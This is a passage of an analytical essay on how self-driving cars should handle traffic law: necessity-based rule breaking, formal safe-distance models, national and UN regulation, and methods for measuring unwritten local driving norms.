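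The permission to break the code is based on the necessity defence. A defendant who pleads necessity admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, the danger must have been real and imminent, the defendant must not have caused it intentionally, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody could be expected to bleed to death rather than break the Vehicle Code.

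D'Amato and colleagues turn this defence into a design rule. The car may break the code only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, the car predicts greater harm from obeying, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else. They drop the condition about who caused the danger because they think a car that created it should still try not to hurt anyone, even if it might lose its defence in court.

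They also replace the weighing of harms with the question of whether there will be a collision, however severe. This is a bigger departure from the law, because a jury could decide that scraping a door was justified to save a pedestrian's life, but the car isn't allowed to make that comparison.

A court also judges necessity for one person after the event, whereas a designer decides in advance for every car. *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (Prakken, 2017) describes a Dutch case in which a roe deer ran onto the road at night and a driver swerved left and crashed into another car. The Dutch Supreme Court held that he could not be expected to accept a real risk of serious injury to himself. Under the three rules, a self-driving car would have to stay in its lane and hit the deer if swerving would endanger the other driver. Both answers can be right, because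 a court may excuse a frightened driver for a swerve that people would not want programmed into every car.

### An unavoidable collision

To make the rules computable, D'Amato and colleagues surround the car with three zones. If someone enters the outer zone, the car may have to brake or steer uncomfortably. The middle zone marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care. The inner zone is the car plus a buffer for sensor error. If the planner predicts that someone will enter the inner zone, a collision is imminent.

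In the main example, a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road in front of the car, which cannot stop in time. A double yellow line divides the lanes. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line, misses the pedestrian and returns to its lane. If a vehicle is coming the other way and crossing would bring the car into the middle zone, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, although it will hit the pedestrian.

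Gerdes justifies this by saying that the car should resolve a conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. The car never compares people's chances of survival, so it doesn't need the survival estimates that Leben's algorithm depends on. The rule also takes into account whether people brought the danger on themselves, which Poszler and her co-authors found contractualism has been criticised for ignoring.

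But Gerdes's justification covers only some of the cases to which the rule applies. D'Amato and colleagues define the "imminent hazard" as whatever is involved in the predicted breach or collision, including breaches that the car itself caused. If the car has misjudged its speed, the hazard can be a blameless pedestrian on a crossing, and the car would still have to hit her rather than enter an oncoming driver's zone. The number of people at risk doesn't matter either, so the car would hit five pedestrians to avoid endangering one driver. D'Amato and colleagues accept this result, citing the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who concluded that it is wrong to violate one person's rights to produce a better overall outcome.

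### What courts have settled

The proposal depends on the law specifying what counts as reasonable care. Most American states base their traffic codes on the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model code that requires drivers to stay within one lane "as nearly as practicable", keep a following distance that is "reasonable and prudent", and drive at a speed that is reasonable and prudent for the conditions.

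Courts have made some of these phrases more precise. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court ruled that drivers may leave their lane to some degree, if it is prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. This partly settles Lin's example of the branch across the road, at least in Texas. Florida courts presume that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent, but *Tozier v. Jarvis* lists three ways to rebut the presumption: a mechanical failure in the rear car, a sudden stop or lane change by the front car, and an illegal stop by the front car. Another Florida court took a provision literally and found that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop.

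Such rulings are scarce, however. D'Amato and colleagues note that most violations go unnoticed, few of the rest lead to a trial, and only a fraction of trials lead to an appeal. A ruling also binds only the courts of its own state. Where there is no ruling, engineers have to use their judgement, and D'Amato and colleagues say their decisions should be held to the same standard of reasonableness as those of human drivers. Engineers may therefore find out whether a court considers a decision reasonable only after somebody has been hurt.

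Prakken reaches a similar conclusion about the Netherlands. Most Dutch traffic rules are concrete because people need clear rules to coordinate, but some contain vague terms. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible" and must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so reasonably. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act more generally forbids anyone to endanger or obstruct traffic. It applies where no specific rule does, and it overrides a specific rule when following that rule would cause danger.

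He concludes that a car could not learn what such terms mean from past cases, because the Dutch decisions are too few and too inconsistent. But he thinks the car needs only a policy that is sure to comply, not the full legal meaning. Government and industry, perhaps with insurers, could agree on such a policy.

### From "reasonable and prudent" to metres

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, offer a policy of this kind called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They describe it as a formal interpretation of the duty of care. It turns five common-sense rules, beginning with "do not hit someone from behind", into conditions that a computer can check.

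For following distance, they assume a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes until it stops. The smallest safe gap, *d*, is the one at which the two cars would just avoid touching:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is *t*, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. After that it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

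Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car stops in 25 m. The rear car covers 10.25 m before it responds, reaching 21 m/s, then another 55.1 m while braking. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

Changing either the response time or the rear car's braking makes a large difference. The last column of this table assumes every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

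| Response time | Rear car's braking | Safe gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 | about 1,590 |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 2.8 | about 1,170 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 | about 2,670 |

All three gaps are "reasonable and prudent" under the same formula, yet the longest is more than twice the shortest. A lane of cars keeping the shortest gap could carry more than twice as many cars as a lane keeping the longest. Whoever chooses the values in the formula therefore decides what counts as reasonable and prudent, including how much safety people give up for how much mobility.

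Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front, but only if the front car brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse. A designer could make the assumption safer by allowing for harder braking. The most cautious version would treat every car ahead as stationary, which would require a gap of 65.4 m in this example and make normal traffic impossible. They conclude that regulators should set the values, which may differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads.

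The assumption about the rear car's braking matters just as much. Suppose its gap of 22 m is based on braking at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the stationary front car at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

For two cars approaching each other, the formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues adds the distances that both cars need to respond and stop. It lets the car on the correct side of the road brake more gently than the car on the wrong side. D'Amato and colleagues think this formula demands considerably more than the law does, because it is designed to guarantee that there are no collisions. Their own zone for the duty of care would be smaller, although they give no figure. They have a practical reason for wanting it small, as the example of the pedestrian shows.

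Suppose an engineer used that formula to decide whether the car may swerve, with both cars at 20 m/s and the same response time and acceleration as in the first row of the table. If the oncoming car brakes at 3 m/s² and the swerving car at 4 m/s², the safe gap is 149 m. If they brake at 6 and 8 m/s², it is 85 m. Suppose also that swerving would leave a gap of 100 m between the cars. With the lower braking values, the swerve would breach the duty of care to the oncoming driver, so the car has to stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian. With the higher values, it may swerve and miss her. The outcome changes because of the assumed braking, even though the three rules stay the same.

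### People who had no say

Even a precise legal standard would be a contract only in a loose sense. According to D'Amato and colleagues, traffic law reflects the balance between safety and mobility that society demands. They infer this from how the law has developed, without measuring what people want. They also overstate social contract theory when they attribute to it the view that drivers' only ethical requirement is to follow the duties defined by law. Contractarians and contractualists both test law by asking whether the people subject to it have reason to accept it.

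Some of those people had no part in making the law. Children walk and cycle on the roads but can't vote, and neither can most foreign visitors. Court rulings are also biased. D'Amato and colleagues note that literal readings of the code often come from appeals by drivers who dispute a traffic stop, usually because the police then found guns or drugs. A pedestrian who thinks cars pass too close is unlikely to appear in such a case.

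Law can still protect people who had little influence on it. The Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, whatever its other provisions allow. Dutch law goes much further. Under Article 185 of the Road Traffic Act, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for harm to pedestrians and cyclists unless the owner can prove force majeure, meaning an event so improbable that no driver could reasonably have allowed for it. The victim doesn't have to show negligence. According to Prakken, suddenly crossing the road or cycling without lights does not count as improbable enough, and if the victim is under 14, the courts almost never accept the defence. The rationale is that motor vehicles are inherently dangerous and that people who choose to drive them accept the risk.

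Prakken reads these liability rules as instructions for driving. A car should avoid collisions at all reasonable cost, expect pedestrians and cyclists to make mistakes, and take extra care near bus stops, crossings and obstacles that hide people. On Gerdes's account, the pedestrian who steps into the road has breached her duty to the car, which then does what it can to avoid her within its lane. In the Netherlands, the car should probably have been going more slowly before she appeared, and its owner will usually have to pay if it hits her. Both countries have a duty of care, but they divide responsibility for mistakes differently, so a planner would need different assumptions in each about what pedestrians may do.

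### When a car may break a rule

Drivers also break traffic rules when no collision is imminent. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) examine two such cases in *Ethics of automated vehicles*: exceeding the speed limit and driving onto the pavement. They consulted experts they knew and drew on a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which received 178 responses from vehicle manufacturers, police forces, law firms, private individuals and others.

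Some respondents would never allow a self-driving car to speed, because any tolerance would become the real limit and because a manoeuvre that needs excess speed should not be started. Others would let it speed briefly to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrived, or to match the traffic around it, and some proposed a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. Nobody supported going much faster than the limit, or speeding just because a passenger asked for it.

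Most respondents would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. British law makes an exception for drivers who go onto a footpath to save a life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. It is less clear what a car should do when an ambulance is stuck behind it. Under D'Amato and colleagues' rules, the car would have to stay on the road because no collision is imminent.

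Prakken would allow more exceptions. Under Dutch law, a driver may go through a red light if it is safe and necessary to get an injured person to hospital, because a general principle permits violations that protect a legitimate interest. He also calls a self-driving car's behaviour "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", since some illegal driving is socially acceptable, such as slightly exceeding the limit in a queue of cars doing the same. Gerdes objects to the speeding example, saying that there is no legal basis for speeding just because humans do, and that obeying traffic law is how people keep control of automated vehicles. D'Amato and colleagues add that if a rule hampers mobility without improving safety, the developer should ask the regulator to change it.

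Excessive caution can be illegal too. Google once limited its cars to 25 mph in 35 mph zones for safety, and police in California stopped one travelling at 24 mph with a long queue behind it, saying it had broken a rule against obstructing the normal flow of traffic. Unpredictable driving is another risk. Reed and colleagues cite a finding by Goodall that automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in part because of when and where they stopped at junctions.

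Reed and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every justified exception in advance, so they propose that cars always apply an ethical goal function, a formula that scores outcomes by weighted moral features. Governments would define the function after public consultation, and each car would use it to work out whether speeding or mounting the kerb was the best option. Reed and colleagues reject the "ethical knob", which would let passengers choose how selfish their car is, because a car on a selfish setting might kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived.

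This would make exceptions more flexible, but Reed and colleagues do not supply the weights, and the consultation shows that people disagree about the cases the weights would have to settle. Until people agree on the weights, the narrow exception that D'Amato and colleagues propose is easier to defend. It applies only to imminent collisions, and an investigator could use the car's records to check whether its conditions were met. Those records also complicate enforcement. Police overlook many small violations by human drivers, but a self-driving car logs its own speed, so the authorities will have to decide whether to prosecute every violation it records.

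### The law at the end of 2026

Several legislatures have passed new laws for self-driving cars, although D'Amato and colleagues thought their approach required none. Germany began with an ethics code, published by a government commission in 2017. In an unavoidable accident, the code forbids any distinction by personal features. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the code. Those who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved, which is close to Gerdes's argument against involving anyone else.

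Parts of this became law in 2021. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) explains that the Act covers vehicles that can drive without a human driver within an approved operating area. Each vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to protecting human life and, if a risk to human life is unavoidable, does not weigh people by personal characteristics. A human technical supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve certain manoeuvres. If something goes wrong, the vehicle must stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights.

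Kriebitz and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving out much of what the code discussed. The Act does not define personal characteristics or specify whether the car may consider how many people are at risk. They ask whether the car may hit a jaywalker rather than someone obeying the law. The answer would affect D'Amato and colleagues' rules, which often leave the danger with the person who broke the law. If jaywalking counted as a personal characteristic, a German regulator might object to a car that gave it any weight.

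Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. It requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles after consulting groups that represent industry, road users and road safety. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. To express this standard as a number, ministers will have to decide which crashes to count and how to estimate what a careful driver would have done. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into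 force in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no national traffic code. State codes are similar because they share a common model, but they differ in detail, and the available defences also vary by state. Texas includes the necessity defence in its criminal code, while some other states recognise it only in case law. Enforcing traffic rules against driverless cars has also required new law. From July 2026, a California statute allows police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

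The first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe approved it on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) then notified the countries in its 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations that they would be treated as having adopted it unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months of 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

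Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The word "reasonable" is therefore as important here as in the Uniform Vehicle Code, and the manufacturer has to propose what it means.

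UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the regulation as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches. It will prevent fragmentation in vehicle approval, because countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, but it will not give them the same traffic rules or liability law. The motoring federation FIA urges caution even about approval. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the measures the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive proof that the technology works.

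### Crossing a border

A car that crosses a border therefore has to change more than its speed limits. For example, a car approved in both countries that drives from Germany into the Netherlands needs the Dutch rules on signs, signals and priority. Its software must specify which of these rules override others, for instance as a rulebook. In the Netherlands, a police officer's instructions take precedence over signs and rules, a temporary sign takes precedence over a permanent one, and the lowest speed limit applies where several conflict. The software also has to account for Dutch cyclists being allowed to ride in pairs, because a pair takes up more of the lane and leaves less room to pass.

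A self-driving car's numerical settings may also have to change between jurisdictions. Dutch liability law gives the owner a reason to allow for more mistakes by pedestrians and cyclists, which means lower speeds near a school or a bus stop. If regulators set the values in the following-distance formula, the gap to the car in front could change at the border. The conditions for breaking a traffic rule could change there too. Even within the United States, engineers could not assume that courts in other states would follow *Leming v. Texas* and excuse a car for leaving its lane to avoid a branch.

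Reed and colleagues propose that an international body define a common format for the ethical goal function and that a ministry in each country set the values. A car would load the local values when it crossed a border. The updates would have to be secure, and passengers must not be able to change them. Manufacturers could still give their cars different driving styles within those limits. The proposal depends on each country being able to write its standard as a set of values, and none of the laws described here takes that form.

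These standards may also vary within a country. In a case that Prakken cites, a Dutch court noted that cyclists riding without lights at night are not unusual in a big city such as Amsterdam. If a careful driver there has to allow for unlit cyclists, the legal duty of care depends partly on how people in that city ride, and no traffic code contains that information.

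## Measuring the unwritten rules of local traffic

Experienced drivers know many rules that aren't in any traffic code. They know whether a flash of the headlights means "go ahead", how small a gap a merging car may take, and whether the driver behind expects them to stop for someone waiting at the kerb. A developer who wants a car to follow these customs has to find out what local drivers do and whether they do it because they think they should.

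### Habits, conventions and norms

A habit may have nothing to do with other people's expectations. Drivers in a hilly town, for example, may brake late only because bends hide the junctions.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), explained how a shared habit can become a rule without anyone decreeing it. When people repeatedly face the same coordination problem, each expects the others to solve it in a certain way and wants to do the same as long as they do. Suppose two cars arrive at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. In one town, a driver flashes her headlights to give way, while in another she does it to announce that she will go first. Either convention works if both drivers know it. A self-driving car that follows the wrong convention may wait for a driver who is also waiting, or meet her halfway across.

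Letting a pedestrian cross is different, because the driver loses a few seconds even if every other driver does it. Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) counts such a rule as a social norm in a group if enough people know it and prefer to follow it provided that they expect most others to follow it and believe most others think they should. A driver who would stop regardless of what anyone else did or thought is acting on a personal conviction, so her stopping is not evidence of a norm.

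A camera at a crossing can record how many drivers stop, but not why. To show that stopping is a norm, a researcher also has to measure what drivers expect of each other and check, ideally by experiment, that they behave differently when those expectations change.

### Paying people to report the norm

If researchers ask drivers what they approve of, the drivers will give their personal opinions. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, instead pay people to predict each other's answers. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating in the group. Someone who privately disagrees with the local norm still has a reason to report it, because she expects everyone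 else to give that answer. The scale has no neutral point, since people trying to match each other might all choose it.

For a crossing, the description might be of a driver approaching at 40 km/h, with plenty of room to stop, while a pedestrian stands at the kerb and looks at the car. The driver could stop, slow down enough to let her cross, keep the same speed, or accelerate to get past first. Krupka and Weber score the four ratings as −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. Here are invented ratings of "keep the same speed" from 100 people in each of three towns:

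| Town | Very inappropriate | Somewhat inappropriate | Somewhat appropriate | Very appropriate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | −0.67 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 0.37 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

Town A has a norm against driving on, and town B tolerates it. In town C the average looks neutral, but people cannot predict each other's answers, so there is no shared norm. Krupka and Weber found something similar when they asked about a person who gives all of a $10 windfall to a stranger. In one group, 43% rated this very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate, and the average was a mild 0.18.

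Their 199 participants, recruited at three American universities, rated two versions of a game in which one person decides how to divide $10. In one version, the decider starts with all the money and can give some away. In the other, both people start with $5 and the decider can give or take money. An $8–$2 split in the decider's favor scored −0.44 if the decider gave $2 and −0.67 if the decider took $3. People therefore judge the action as well as the outcome. A survey about merging would have to distinguish a car that forces its way into a gap from one that another driver lets in, even though both end up in the same place.

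Krupka and Weber also connect the ratings to behaviour by assuming that an action's value to a person is *V* + *γN*, where *V* is the value of the money it brings, *N* is its rating and *γ* is how much the person cares about norms. In their data, people would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate rather than inappropriate.

On the road, a driver's sacrifice could be measured in seconds. Suppose stopping delays her by 6 seconds and has an approval rating of 0.90 in both towns. In town A, stopping is rated 1.57 points higher than driving on, so she stops if a point of approval is worth more than 3.8 seconds to her. In town B, the difference is only 0.53 points, so she stops only if a point is worth more than 11.3 seconds. A driver who values a point at 5 seconds in both towns will therefore stop in town A and drive on in town B.

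#### Whose judgement to match

Raters' answers depend on whose answers they are asked to match. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, asked 155 students at an American business school about restaurant tips and punctuality. The students tried to match the answers of other students at the university and, separately, of people born in the same country as them, then gave their personal opinions. Their ratings changed with the group, in line with customs described in sources such as travel guides, and fitted those customs better than their personal opinions did. A developer could similarly ask a city's residents to match the answers of other drivers there, or of pedestrians.

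The study is good evidence for the method but weak evidence about any particular country. Its participants came from 19 countries, but 109 of them were born in the United States, and 11 countries had one participant each. Comparing driving norms between cities would need a proper sample from each one.

Payment matters most when raters have something to gain from a particular answer. *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026) reports three studies with 5,114 participants in total. In the first, paying raters to match other raters' answers did not significantly improve attention or understanding. In another, 2,512 people judged a pay rule that would either benefit or penalise them. Without a bonus for matching, those who stood to gain rated the rule as more appropriate than those who stood to lose. With the bonus, the difference disappeared. Drivers have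 a similar interest in claiming that nobody minds if they don't stop, so a survey about yielding should probably pay for matching answers.

Whether the raters usually drive or walk may matter less. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that people who divided money, people who received it and uninvolved third parties reported much the same norm. This finding may not carry over to traffic, because those roles lasted only for the experiment, whereas some people have driven for decades and hardly ever walk.

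A bigger worry in traffic is that raters could earn the bonus by repeating the highway code. Fallucchi and colleagues tested a related problem by adding a sentence about what is "very socially appropriate" to one of their stories. They found no sign that payment made people rely on it, but the highway code is a much more familiar cue. Researchers could check for this by including a manoeuvre that is illegal but considerate, such as crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room. If everyone rates it as very inappropriate in a town where drivers do it every day, they may be reporting the law instead of the custom.

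### Counting what drivers do

Recorded traffic can show whether drivers behave as the survey suggests. The obvious measure at a crossing is the yielding rate, the share of drivers who let a waiting pedestrian cross. It depends heavily on which drivers the researcher counts, so two cities could appear to have different norms merely because researchers counted differently. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 46 m to stop if the driver takes a second to react and brakes gently, at 3 m/s². Suppose 200 drivers reach the crossing while a pedestrian is waiting, 60 of them were too close to stop when the pedestrian arrived, and 70 of the others yield. The yielding rate is 35% of all drivers, but 50% of those who could have stopped.

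Following distance is usually measured as the time between the rear of one car and the front of the next passing the same point. Only cars in a stream of traffic should count, because a 20-second gap doesn't show how close a driver is willing to get. The result can be compared with the safe-distance formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which gave gaps of 1.1 or 2.0 seconds at 72 km/h, depending on the assumed braking. If local drivers usually keep 1.1 seconds, other cars will often move into the space in front of a self-driving car that keeps 2.0.

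Merging and turning across traffic call for another measure, the critical gap, which is the gap that half of drivers would accept. A driver waiting to pull out of a side road rejects some gaps and then accepts one. Her minimum can't be observed directly, but if she is consistent, it lies between the longest gap she rejected and the one she accepted.

The simplest method pools every gap, calculates the share drivers accepted at each length, and finds the length at which that share reaches 50%. This gives too much weight to cautious drivers, because they reject several gaps before taking one. Suppose half the drivers in a town would take any gap over 4 seconds and the other half only gaps over 6 seconds, and that gaps of 5 and 7 seconds are equally common. Of 100 bold drivers, about 50 meet a 5-second gap first and take it. A hundred cautious drivers reject about 100 such gaps while waiting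 for a 7-second one. In the pooled data, drivers accepted only a third of the 5-second gaps, although half of the drivers would have accepted one.

A better method uses only two figures for each driver, the longest rejected gap *r* and the accepted gap *a*. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of drivers whose minimum acceptable gap is below *t* seconds. The probability that a driver's minimum lies between *r* and *a* is *F*(*a*) − *F*(*r*). The researcher multiplies these probabilities for all drivers and chooses the curve *F* that makes the product largest. The critical gap is the value of *t* at which *F*(*t*) reaches one half.

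Even a good estimate can reflect traffic conditions as well as local norms. Drivers waiting to cross or join heavy traffic may take a short gap because they would otherwise wait a long time. A fair comparison between cities therefore needs junctions with similar traffic, speeds and visibility.

### Inferring preferences from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the preferences behind such choices from what drivers did. It finds the weights on features such as delay, comfort and distance from other cars that would make those choices most likely. A common version assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total score, which is the weighted sum of its features.

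Suppose that pulling out of a side road saves 5 seconds but adds one unit of risk, and that drivers do it three times out of four. Pulling out is then three times as likely as waiting, so its score must be higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If *w* is the weight on a second saved and *k* the weight on a unit of risk, 5*w* − *k* = 1.1. Many pairs of weights fit this equation. Suppose also that at another junction, pulling out saves 2 seconds for the same risk and drivers do it half the time, so 2*w* − *k* = 0. Together the equations give *w* = 0.37 and *k* = 0.73, which means these drivers treat one unit of risk as equal to two seconds of delay.

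A planner needs this kind of exchange rate. But the drivers set it, and part of the risk may fall on people who had no say, such as a cyclist on the main road.

#### Social value orientation

Drivers also differ in how much they care about each other's delay. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, represent this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology. It is an angle, *φ*, in the formula

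*g* = cos(*φ*) × reward to self + sin(*φ*) × reward to other

An egoist has an angle of 0° and counts only her own reward. A "prosocial" driver, at 45°, gives equal weight to her own reward and the other person's, and a pure altruist, at 90°, counts only the other person's. A competitive driver, at −45°, enjoys the other person's loss.

Suppose a self-driving car needs to turn across the path of an oncoming driver. If she brakes for it, she loses 2 units of reward and the car's passengers gain 5. She should brake if 5 sin(*φ*) is greater than 2 cos(*φ*), which is true for angles above about 22°. The car predicts her path for each possible angle and compares the predictions with what she does. If she slows down, it raises its estimate of *φ* and can start to turn.

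The estimate's accuracy depends on the rewards the car assumes. If braking actually lowers the driver's reward by 4 units, perhaps because a lorry is close behind, she should brake only if her angle is above 39°. A car that still assumes a loss of 2 units will mistake a considerate driver for an egoist when she doesn't slow down.

Schwarting and his co-authors learned the rewards from recordings of human driving on US Highway 101, and tested the model on 92 merges from the same collection. They compared its predictions with those of a model that treats other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. The error is the average squared distance between predicted and actual positions:

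| Model | Error relative to the obstacle model |
|---|---|
| Drivers respond to each other, all egoists | 0.947 |
| Best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Angle updated during the interaction | 0.753 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing for different and changing attitudes to others. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the rest (*p* < 0.002).

In one of the merges, a driver in the main lane seemed egoistic at first, more prosocial as she dropped back to let a car in, and egoistic again once she had closed the gap. Her personality is unlikely to have changed twice in a few seconds, so the angle must partly measure the situation. It can still be used to predict her next move, but it is a poor description of a driver and a worse one of a city. The test also can't show how drivers elsewhere would compare, because all of its human data came from one American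 motorway.

#### What newer work has added

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) notes that researchers still had no measure of social preference that worked across different traffic scenarios, and builds a simple model of interaction meant to supply one. Without such a measure, a researcher who recorded merges in one city and left turns in another could not tell whether a difference in behaviour came from the people or the manoeuvres. Researchers could also check their results by giving the recorded drivers a questionnaire. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a widely used one, the SVO Slider Measure, which has six main items.

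Drivers also copy one another. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, describes a design by Landolfi and Dragan that rewards a car for following the vehicles around it. To stay safe, the car must work out whom to follow, when, and in what respects. Imitation also complicates measurement. If 20 cars speed because the leading car does, their tracks are not 20 independent pieces of evidence that local drivers accept speeding.

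Other researchers use the angle to set the car's own behaviour. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) restricts it to between 0° and 90° so that the car will yield to a pedestrian when necessary to avoid danger. It also does the heavy calculation during training, so the car has less to compute on the road. According to *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), the best angle for traffic as a whole lies somewhere between fully selfish and fully altruistic. But its "social" reward sums only the rewards of other vehicles, so the best angle on that measure could still be bad for pedestrians.

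### When the local custom is a bad one

All these methods could accurately reproduce a dangerous custom. For example, a planner trained on recordings of motorcycle-taxi drivers in Kampala, Uganda, would learn to speed. Raisaro (2026), in *Incentives Justifying Nonconformity*, studied 360 of these drivers and found from GPS data that, on average, they broke the speed limit at least once on 84% of trips.

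Speeding also has social approval among the drivers. In a survey experiment, they judged colleagues who regularly speed to be cooler and more skilled than others, though not better paid. Customers dislike speeding, and the drivers know this. In a survey of 386 commuters, people were willing to pay 8% more for a ride without speeding.

Raisaro then tested whether colleagues' opinions affected how people drove. For ten days, some drivers could earn money by keeping to the speed limit, while a comparison group received a similar sum regardless of how they drove. Compliance in the comparison group was 14%. It was 4.5 percentage points higher among drivers who received the offer privately, and 9.2 points higher among those whose colleagues knew how much they could earn. Raisaro's explanation is that a driver whose colleagues know about the money has an excuse for going slowly.

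The difference between the two offers is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but it is the kind of evidence Bicchieri's test requires, because drivers acted differently when they had less to fear from their colleagues' judgement. Speeding in Kampala may therefore be a genuine norm among drivers but unacceptable to their passengers. A norm survey there would need to cover what passengers and pedestrians approve of as well as what drivers do.

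#### Copying wise drivers

*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (Gibea and Uszkai, 2026) proposes that cars should copy good local drivers instead of average ones. *Phronesis* is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which for a driver means knowing what is permissible in a particular place, and how and when to do it. In Bucharest, a wise driver reacts quickly when the light turns green, but in Thessaloniki, where many people ride mopeds and scooters, she drives less aggressively. Gibea and Uszkai don't think software can be wise, because it cannot act for moral reasons, so they ask only that it behave as a wise driver would.

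Two junctions in Bucharest illustrate unwritten traffic rules. At one, drivers going straight on or left share a single lane until further lanes open up beside it. At rush hour they drive over a painted island to reach the new lanes early, which frees space for the cars behind. At the other, some drivers turning right queued in the third lane, while others passed them in the second lane and then moved into a fourth. This looked like queue-jumping, and some drivers in the queue responded by blocking the way. After several years, the authorities made the manoeuvre official by putting up a barrier that kept the third lane separate and let cars from the second lane into the fourth.

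Crossing the island resembles one of Lewis's conventions, since drivers gain from it as long as the others expect it. The right-turn manoeuvre lacked that acceptance before the barrier, as the blocking shows. But Gibea and Uszkai give no traffic counts, surveys or crash figures for either place. Their claim that crossing the island endangers nobody needs testing, which the methods above could do fairly cheaply.

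They recognise the risk of treating a habit as virtuous just because it is common. They answer that cars would copy only virtuous driving, that pedestrians, cyclists and others would have a say in the design, and that the proposal covers only some traffic problems. The first answer works only if somebody can already identify virtuous driving, which is the point in dispute. Giving pedestrians and cyclists a say is more promising, because it includes people whom the drivers' custom may have ignored.

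The choice also arises when a company prepares its training data. A car trained without any breaches of the traffic code will always join the right-turn queue, while one trained on all the data may learn to push in selfishly. Gibea and Uszkai want the people who label the data to mark which departures from the rules were wise. D'Amato and colleagues are stricter. Their car may break the traffic code only to avoid an imminent collision, so it could not cross the painted island.

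#### Predictability

The main argument for following custom is that a car that ignores it will surprise people. Schwarting and colleagues define socially compliant driving as driving that others can predict. They cite a 2018 analysis of crashes involving self-driving cars in California, in which human drivers had rear-ended the car in 57% of cases, often because it did something unexpected. The figure is old, and rear-end collisions can have other causes, but the concern is reasonable. For example, a car that stops at a green light as a courtesy to someone turning may cause a crash.

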